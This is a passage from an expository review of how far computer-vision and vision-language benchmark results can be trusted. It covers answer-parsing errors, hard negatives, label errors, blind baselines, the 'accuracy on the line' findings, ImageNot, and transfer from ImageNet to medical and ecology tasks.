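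Comparing POPE scores between papers is also risky because evaluation code can misread a model's answers. A language model chooses among *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and "Yes" at the start of a text can be a different token from "Yes" after a space. Jayakumar and Thilak found evaluation code that decides the answer by comparing the scores of two particular tokens, neither of which LLaVA-1.5 produced in 9,000 answers. Reading its answers this way raised the number of wrong "yes" answers on the adversarial version from 182 to 842 and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1. Five of the six papers they surveyed report gains on the adversarial version that are smaller than this drop. None of the six states how it read the answers, so the effect on their results is unknown.

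### Two captions or thousands of candidates

Image search provides a way to judge how representative the negatives in a caption test are. A search program has to rank the right picture above every other picture in the collection, and the negatives that matter are those it ranks near the top. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) uses this standard to check the negatives of SugarCrepe and of SVO-Probes, a benchmark in which the wrong picture differs from the caption in its subject, verb or object.

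Beňová and colleagues took 100 captions and 100 pictures from each collection and had six models search for the best matches. People judged the top ten results of each model on SVO-Probes, and OpenAI's o3 judged most of those on the COCO images behind SugarCrepe. The *mined* negatives were the items that a model had ranked highly and a judge had found wrong. For each query, the researchers then measured how often a model ranked the right item above a negative, changing only where the negative came from. For the mined negatives, they tested each model on those from the other models' results, because its own mistakes would be hard for it by construction. The figures are averages over the six models.

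| Search | Random negatives | Handcrafted negatives | Mined negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes, caption to picture | 98.3% | 90.6% | 81.4% |
| SVO-Probes, picture to caption | 99.1% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| SugarCrepe, picture to caption | 100% | 94.8% | 98.8% |

On SVO-Probes, the handcrafted negatives were easier than the mined ones for every model, by 6 to 11 points. For the caption "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle", all six models ranked the right picture above the handcrafted alternative, but five ranked another wrong picture from the collection above the right one. Ten mined negatives were as hard as 209 to 431 random ones, so adding random negatives is an inefficient way to make a test resemble a search.

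SugarCrepe showed the opposite pattern, with handcrafted negatives harder than mined ones. Filtering the captions may have contributed to this, but the design of the comparison also matters. The mined negatives exclude anything in the model's own top ten, so they can rank above the correct item only if the model placed that item lower than tenth. For SugarCrepe's pictures, a correct caption was in the top ten 78% to 95% of the time. Each picture also has five correct captions, and the highest-scoring one is compared with the negatives. The two benchmarks therefore do not show that filtering makes handcrafted negatives realistic.

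A model's success on a query's handcrafted negatives did not predict its success in the search for the same query. But each model failed the handcrafted test on only 14 to 35 of the queries, so Beňová and colleagues could have missed a moderate link.

Large candidate sets also contain unlabelled positives, the problem that Tommasi and colleagues raised about borrowed negatives in object detection. The models' first result was right for 6% to 21% of the queries by SVO-Probes' own labels, but for 54% to 90% by the human judges' labels.

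### Errors that hard negatives bring

Plausible objects that are labelled absent are also more likely to be in the picture. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck every object in POPE. Of the supposedly absent objects, 0.3% were present and 1.3% were unclear in the random version, compared with 2.2% and 7.3% in the adversarial version. COCO's annotators had overlooked chairs behind a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in a bowl of coleslaw. Out of 1,500 questions, the adversarial shares amount to about 33 objects that are present and 110 that are unclear. These numbers are large relative to the 182 "yes" answers from LLaVA-1.5 that were scored as wrong, some of which may have been right.

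The questions about present objects had even more errors, with 9.3% of labels wrong and 13.8% unclear. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the unclear cases, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth in average F1, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. People asked to choose the true caption in a sample of SCoDA were right about 94% of the time, so SCoDA may also contain a few bad items.

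Hard negatives can also introduce new clues to the right answer. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) uses image annotations to build CompHall, a test with three options per question. Some questions ask how a whole and a part relate, and one kind of wrong option swaps the two, as in "the pants are wearing the man". On 500 of these questions, six models scored between 66% and 95% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, compared with 33% for guessing. With one wording of the instructions, every model scored higher with the grey image than with the real one.

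Chodavarapu then trained three models on CompHall's questions and their wrong options. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% with the image, which could be chance, and from 39.2% to 44.6% without it, so it had mostly learned patterns in the text. The training also taught the models something visual. All three improved on spatial-relation questions from a separate benchmark, CV-Bench, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B rose from 62.8% to 85.9% while its accuracy without the image stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

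After the training, LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" to 62% of the questions in POPE's adversarial version, up from 43%, although the correct answer to half of them is "no". Accuracy fell by 4.8 points on this version but rose by 2.6 points on the random version, so a test with only random absent objects would have shown an improvement. The hard negatives were probably not the cause of the increase in "yes" answers, since training on the correct answers alone raised the share to 59%. Every CompHall question is about objects that are in the picture, so the training gave the model no practice in saying that an object is absent, which may explain the increase.

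Training with hard negatives also has mixed effects on caption tests. Gandhi and colleagues compared how well models check a detail in a short caption about that detail alone and in a full caption. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives, scored 5.9 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe and recognised single details better, but its performance dropped more than CLIP's when moving from short to full captions (3.7 against 2.3). FSC-CLIP, which is also trained on hard negatives, had a smaller drop than CLIP, so the effect depends on the training method.

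### What a blind baseline can detect

If a blind model either knows an answer or guesses, its accuracy a depends on the share k of questions it can answer from the clues and on the accuracy c of guessing:

a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The best blind score on SugarCrepe, 82.4% with two options, gives a k of 65%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NExT-QA without the question, k falls from 53% with the original options to 7% with the replacements. Real models do not fit the formula exactly, but it puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale, which raw accuracy does not.

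A better blind model may find more clues, so k is only a lower limit on how much a test's clues reveal about the answers. A blind score near chance is therefore weak evidence that the test has no such clues, as SugarCrepe's filter showed. The result also applies only to the input the researcher withheld, so a multiple-choice test needs separate runs without the image and without the question.

A high blind score shows that a model could answer the questions without the image, but a model that uses the image may get the same questions right. CLIP scores well where SugarCrepe's false captions replace an object, and it would be wrong to attribute all of that score to clues in the text. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without the image, as Chodavarapu did, measures how much the image adds on that test. It does not show whether the model would use the image on a test without such clues.

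Blind baselines cannot detect mislabelled or unrepresentative negatives either. A caption labelled false can pass every text-only check even if it is true of the image. Similarly, a set of far-fetched absent objects may have no clues in its wording but still lead to an underestimate of how often a model reports plausible objects that are absent. Finding these errors requires human review or comparing the negatives with the candidates that appear in actual use.

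The blank-image baseline can also fail. Given a blank image and counting questions from CV-Bench, the models in Chodavarapu's study answered "0" to between 32% and 99% of the questions, although "0" was the correct answer to only 0.1% of them. Their accuracy was lower than guessing would give, so it doesn't show whether the text contained clues. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found that the newer Qwen3-VL models refused to answer, or pointed out that the image was blank, in 93% to 98% of cases. If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, these models will appear to find no clues. Researchers can avoid this by recording the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, or by using an unrelated photograph instead of a blank image.

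## How far benchmark results hold on other data and in practical use

Even a test that gives away no answers can mislead people, depending on what they use it for. Someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job needs its *score* to hold, so that 90% on the benchmark means about 90% in use. Someone choosing between two models needs only the *ranking* to hold. Researchers who spend years raising scores on a benchmark need that *progress* to carry over to some task outside it.

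One of these claims can be false while another is true. In this invented example, three models are tested on a benchmark of web photographs, and two companies then use them.

| Model | Benchmark | Sorting customers' phone pictures | Reading microscope slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 70% | 48% | 88.0% |
| Newer | 80% | 57% | 88.5% |
| Newest | 90% | 66% | 89.0% |

On the phone pictures, every score is 22 to 24 points lower than on the benchmark, so the benchmark scores are a poor estimate of performance in use. The ranking is the same, though, and most of the progress carries over, since a 20-point gain on the benchmark becomes an 18-point gain in use. On the slides the ranking also holds, but the same 20-point gain becomes a gain of only one point. The *slope*, the gain in use per point gained on the benchmark, is 0.9 for the phone pictures and 0.05 for the slides.

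Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a careful re-creation of ImageNet's test set and by around 40 points on ObjectNet, but the models' rankings have held up much better.

### The line between old scores and new ones

On one of the easier versions of ImageNetV2 that Recht and colleagues built, none of the 13 best models moved more than one place in the top-5 accuracy ranking. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this holds. They took pairs of datasets with the same classes and trained many models on one dataset of each pair, varying the model design, settings, training length and number of images. They then tested each model on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on and on the other dataset. The study involved more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations.

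They plotted each model as a point, with its native accuracy on one axis and its new accuracy on the other. Both axes use the inverse of Φ, the transformation that turned the ImageNetV2 losses into a nearly constant shift. On this scale the points often lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(native accuracy) + b

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

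| Native data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | Camera traps at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Camera traps at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

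A high R² means that the line predicts the new score well from the old one, even when the new score is much lower. Changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of native training data moved it along the line and hardly ever off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes produced a different line, as it did for the camera traps.

Miller and colleagues also show how such a line can arise in a simplified world with two classes. Each image is a point in a space of d dimensions. The points of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with spread σ. In the new data, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α and the spread by a factor γ, and the centres also move some way in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

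Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(native accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with a native accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%, regardless of how they were built. The random movement has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a given classifier depends on. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

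This argument assumes that the direction of the change is unrelated to the classifier. The formula no longer applies if models have learned to rely on the feature that changes, such as the colour of one hospital's stain. The shape of the change also matters. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10's test images, R² was only 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, which in the simplified setting amounts to a larger spread.

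### Training the same designs on different images

Those tests apply a trained model to new data. They do not show whether researchers would have arrived at the same designs if the field had competed on a different benchmark. To test this, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset that matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but shares none of its classes. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion image-text pairs. A text-only model chose them by their captions, and no one checked the labels. A classifier could tell ImageNot's images from ImageNet's 97.0% of the time, which means the total variation distance between the two datasets is at least 0.94.

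Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and compared their ranking with that of publicly available versions trained on ImageNet. To avoid adjusting models toward the ranking they hoped to see, they fixed the tuning rules beforehand and gave every architecture the same budget. The two rankings were identical.

Models scored far lower on ImageNot (about 40% to 60%) than on ImageNet (57% to 85%). But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each score by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the improvements matched almost exactly, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. In percentage points, its gain over AlexNet was 28 on ImageNet and about 20 on ImageNot, so how well progress carries over depends partly on whether it is measured as a ratio or a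 difference.

This is strong evidence that the better designs did not owe their lead to ImageNet's particular classes and hand-checked labels. It is weaker evidence about the ranking of similar designs, because the nine tested are milestones from a decade of work and are far apart in performance. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that similar designs have overlapping error bars. ImageNot's pictures also come from the web, like ImageNet's, and were drawn from a collection filtered with CLIP, so the experiment provides no evidence about images from other sources, such as microscope slides.

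In their review of alternatives to ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka also conclude that scores fall sharply while rankings stay mostly stable. Rankings are less stable when the leads are small. *DINOv3* reports that its model trails SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder by 0.7 to 0.9 points on ImageNet's validation set but is level with them on ImageNetV2 and on a relabelled version of the validation images. A gap that small on a validation set so widely used for tuning is poor evidence that one model is better.

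The pattern is similar for current models that answer questions about video. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) compares them on synthetic videos and on 572 real ones, and some models that lead on the synthetic videos fall behind on the real ones. Large differences between models carry over to the real videos. Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, accuracy rises with each increase in size, from 56.0% to 80.3% on the synthetic videos and from 65.7% to 82.2% on the real ones. Among the top models, Kimi K3 beats the much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 2.2 points on the real videos, but with 572 videos that difference could easily be due to chance.

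### When a better native score goes with a worse new one

Model rankings can also reverse on new data. Suppose slides with tumours tend to be a little darker than other slides in the hospitals that supplied the training data, but lighter in a new hospital. The more a model relies on darkness to detect tumours, the higher it scores on a test set from the original hospitals and the lower it scores in the new one.

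Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found with real images that models more accurate on data like their training data can be less accurate on data from elsewhere. They used Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, on which models predict whether a patch contains tumour. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In some runs they trained 24 copies at once and pushed them to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the unseen hospital first rose with accuracy on data from the training hospitals, then fell. They also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets, one of which was text.

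Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this decline because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes through the data, the decline disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar native scores but very different scores at the new hospital.

The clearest declines come from models that the researchers deliberately made different from one another and that few people would use in practice. But the decline also appeared with ordinary training, over a narrow range of native scores. Developers commonly keep the version with the best native score, so they can discard the one that would do best on other data.

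Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one way a model can do well on its native test set but worse on new data. A model trained until it makes no mistakes on its training images must also fit any wrong labels among them. It can do that only by using features unrelated to the class, and each of those makes it more sensitive to changes that should not matter. Such features may stay much the same in the native test set but change in new data.

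Sanyal and colleagues tested more than 400 networks on satellite images, using a dataset in which the class of object was tied to the region of the world. They also corrupted the labels, with a noise probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised the noisy labels, those with higher native accuracy (accuracy on test images from the same dataset) tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary satellite images. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks memorised them.

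More training data did not help in the simulations, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. The simulations show that wrong labels can reverse a ranking, but they don't show that this happens often. The simulated labels were wrong far more often than the roughly 6% in ImageNet's validation set, and the link between region and class was artificial.

### Reversals that an average hides

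A positive relation on a whole test set can conceal a negative one on most of it. In another invented example, two models move from familiar hospitals to a new one, where 77% of the images are of one type and 23% of another:

| Model | Familiar hospitals | New hospital, first type | New hospital, second type | New hospital, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 70% | 50% | 65.4% |
| Newer | 90% | 67% | 75% | 68.8% |

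The newer model is better at the new hospital on average, although it is worse on more than three quarters of the images there.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in six image collections and one text collection. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models to tell normal images from abnormal ones, using four public collections for training and a fifth, from a different hospital system, for testing. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between native and new accuracy was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for the images on which the correlation was most negative, based on which images each model classified correctly. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

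An algorithm that searches for a reversal may find one in noise, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others, including models of entirely different designs. They also tested random subsets, which kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was near zero. Difficult images alone therefore do not explain the reversal.

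The size of the subset found varied widely between datasets. In VLCS, built from the four datasets that Khosla and colleagues had used, 800 of the 2,656 LabelMe images had a correlation below −0.3. In a collection where models learn from photographs and artwork and are then tested on sketches, only 250 of 3,929 did.

It is harder to say what the images in a subset have in common. The X-ray subset contains more patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and a different mix of patients by sex and race. When Salaudeen and colleagues had other models describe the subsets of natural photographs, the descriptions were inconsistent. A subset that nobody can describe suggests that the average result is misleading, but a hospital cannot use it to decide which patients the model should not be used for.

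Vision-language models that were not trained specifically on the native data did not show the reversal. Their scores on the native images and on the selected subsets were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because both sets of images are equally unfamiliar to such models, or equally familiar if their training data included these public datasets.

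The linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data may look more universal than it is, partly because of which test sets were chosen. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular tests of how models perform on new data leave out the harmful changes, those in which a misleading clue stops working.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined benchmarks for methods meant to stop models from relying on misleading clues. They found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark that most resembles their own problem.

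### Does progress on ImageNet help with other tasks?

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are better starting points for training on other datasets. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and retrained each on six datasets collected for practical purposes, tuning every network extensively on every dataset. This is an easier test than cross-dataset testing because the networks learn from the new images.

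Across the full range of networks, higher ImageNet scores went with better results, but the gains mostly stopped among networks scoring above 70%. The slopes below use a scale from 0 to 100 for every score.

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 0.11 | 0.17 |
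| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Find skin cancer in photographs | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a crop disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade diabetic eye damage | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellites | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of about three points on the protein images, one on the camera traps and half a point or less on the rest. Each line is based on at most 19 networks, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the six does. The table is therefore good evidence that the gains were small and inconsistent, but it does not establish that they were larger on the protein images than on the crop leaves.

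A flat line could also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. Fang and colleagues checked this by comparing their results with winning entries on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. For eye damage, the winning team reached an agreement score of 0.936 with the clinicians' grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues' own networks gained at least 0.03 from larger images, more varied alterations of the training images and additional data. With these changes, ResNet-50 and the more elaborate Inception-ResNet v2 both reached 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. The task therefore had room for improvement, but the gains did not come from using networks that do better on ImageNet.

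In the cassava competition, very different networks also performed similarly. The winner reported 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% for three networks, one of them the small MobileNet, and 91.3% for all of them combined. On EuroSAT, by contrast, the zero slope between ImageNet and EuroSAT accuracy is weak evidence about ImageNet, because every network with more than 60% on ImageNet scored above 98.5%. For melanoma, Fang and colleagues found a stronger link with ImageNet when they measured plain accuracy instead of how well a network ranks the images.

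Kornblith and others had earlier found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently did better on twelve other datasets. Fang and colleagues, who did not find this pattern on six practical datasets, traced the twelve and found that all came from the web, many through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy, so the procedure does not explain the disagreement. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the six practical datasets are also further from ImageNet than the twelve.

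The most likely explanation is a bias that ImageNet shares with the twelve datasets. Most photographs on the web are pictures that somebody chose to take and publish, while camera traps and microscopes produce other kinds of images. Selection bias and capture bias could therefore both be responsible, and the experiment cannot separate them. Six datasets is also a small sample, and they differ from the twelve in more than their source.

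Broader training data helped somewhat. Fang and colleagues also retrained CLIP models, and the large version beat all 19 networks on four of the six datasets. When they kept the model design the same and changed only the pretraining data, CLIP's data improved results on the camera-trap, protein and cassava-leaf datasets.

### Newer encoders on ecology and medicine

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared ImageNet accuracy with performance on nine ecology tasks for 46 more recent encoders, each scored with linear probes. The tasks included identifying plankton in microscope images, individual beluga whales, and animal behaviour in drone footage. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the average ecology score. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 for all the encoders and 0.42 for those above 75%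 on ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Mean of the nine ecology tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 |

The encoder that scores highest on ImageNet also scores highest on the ecology tasks, but among the other encoders, ImageNet scores predict ecology scores poorly. DINOv2 and AIMv2 tie on ImageNet but differ by almost five points on the ecology tasks. BioCLIP 2, a model made for biology, trails DINOv2 by more than six points on ImageNet but matches it on the ecology tasks.

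Stevens calculates that choosing between two encoders by ImageNet accuracy gives the wrong choice about 30% of the time when both score above 75%. The calculation applies the formula (1 − ρ)/2 to Spearman's rank correlation ρ, but that formula is meant for Kendall's τ, a different measure of agreement. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a ρ of 0.42 corresponds to a wrong choice about 36% of the time.

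The fall from 0.55 to 0.42 is weak evidence that the underlying relation changes, because encoders above 75% lie closer together and a narrower range weakens any correlation even if the relation stays the same. The same applies to the 70% cut-off in Fang and colleagues' study. The uncertainty range for the lower figure, 0.15 to 0.65, also includes the higher one. Stevens acknowledges that freezing the encoders probably understates how well some of them would do after full retraining.

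*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports competitive results for DINOv3 on two chest X-ray datasets, but larger versions of the model were not reliably better. On whole-slide images of tissue, DINOv3 did only about as well as a generic ResNet-50 and much worse than specialised models. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs may learn too little about the fine textures that matter in tissue slides.

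### New hospitals, new cameras, later years

The hardest test of a trained model is to use it somewhere new without further training. In the Camelyon17 experiment of Miller and colleagues, models that were right on 95% of patches from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, so a hospital could not have identified a good model from its accuracy at the familiar hospitals.

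The main cause is probably capture bias, because hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Training on heavily altered images considerably reduced the spread, which fits that explanation, but did not eliminate it. Patients may also differ between hospitals. Miller and colleagues also point out that patches from one slide resemble one another. A test set from one hospital can therefore contain far fewer independent cases than images, which would make scores there vary more from model to model. Guan and Zhou's tumour model got much worse at one new hospital and slightly better at another, which also suggests that results at a single outside hospital poorly predict results at the next.

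The bias is harder to identify for the chest X-rays. The fifth collection differs from the other four in patients, equipment and possibly labelling, so selection, capture and label bias are all plausible. Other studies have found that a model can tell nearly perfectly which public collection an X-ray came from, so the images certainly contain clues that could lead to capture bias. The patients in Salaudeen and colleagues' subset also differed from the rest, which suggests selection bias. Nobody has separated the effects of capture and selection bias here.

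Camera traps photograph whatever passes, from a fixed position, by day and in infrared at night. In one of Salaudeen and colleagues' tests, 2,980 models were trained on ten classes at three locations and tested on 6,122 images from a fourth. Accuracy at the training locations and accuracy at the new one had a correlation of 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 of the new images, the correlation was −0.77, so models that did better at the training locations tended to do worse. The images in this subset show partly hidden animals or were taken in infrared, while the rest resemble the training images, for example a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

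Capture bias is a good explanation for the gap in accuracy between old and new camera sites, because the species are the same but they appear differently in the images. Selection bias is another possible explanation, since some species are probably more common at one site than at another. Results from Miller and colleagues indirectly support the role of viewpoint. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy at both old and new sites and changed the linear relationship between the two. They suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles had taught the networks to handle unfamiliar ones. For satellite images, which are all taken from above, pretraining raised accuracy without changing this relationship.

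The satellite test is also the most encouraging case. Miller and colleagues took models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013, tested them on pictures from 2016 to 2018, and scored each model by its result in the region of the world where it did worst. The models ranked almost the same on the newer pictures as on the older ones. Selection bias by date and place is the most likely reason for any drop in scores, because what people build changes over time and differs between regions, though newer satellites may also take pictures that look different.

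### Comparing methods without resembling the world

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark can be useful without resembling the setting where people will use the model, because its main job is to rank methods reliably. They argue that ImageNot did this even though its labels were noisy, its classes were arbitrary and accuracy was 17 to 25 points lower than on ImageNet. On this view, worries about whether progress on ImageNet was real may be overstated. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' description of the research programme behind ImageNot, presents benchmarks as the only mechanism that regulates a field where researchers otherwise experiment as they please. To serve that purpose, benchmarks have to reward better methods.

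This defence is right in many respects. The designs that did best on ImageNet also did best on a dataset that shared none of ImageNet's classes or images, and researchers could tell that ResNet improved on AlexNet without estimating how far ImageNet differs from the visual world. A dataset's bias can lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing how the models compare, as in the phone-picture column of the invented table.

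Salaudeen and Hardt say that their claim concerns benchmarks as tools for advancing research and should not be extended to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do. The evidence suggests further limits. Rankings have been dependable when the methods differ widely in performance and the new images come from the same broad source, usually the web. They have been much less dependable among the leading models, on specialised images such as tissue slides, and wherever a clue that helped in training disappears or changes its meaning. A practitioner choosing among today's best encoders for a new kind of camera is usually in one of those situations.

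As a compromise, Fang and colleagues suggest comparing methods on a varied set of practical tasks instead of one large web dataset. For all their datasets except EuroSAT, adding a network's average score on the other practical tasks predicted its accuracy better than ImageNet accuracy alone. The tasks differ considerably from one another, and they may be useful together because they do not all share the biases of web images.

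For a particular use, a modest sample of images from that use is more useful than any of these rankings. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy will usually be within about 4 points of that on 400 labelled images, and within about 2.5 points on 1,000. Either sample is enough to distinguish a model that works from one that guesses, as the hospital in the Camelyon17 test would have needed to do, but not to separate two models a point apart. These error ranges apply only if the images are independent. A thousand patches cut from five patients' slides provide an amount of information much closer to that of five independent images than of a thousand.
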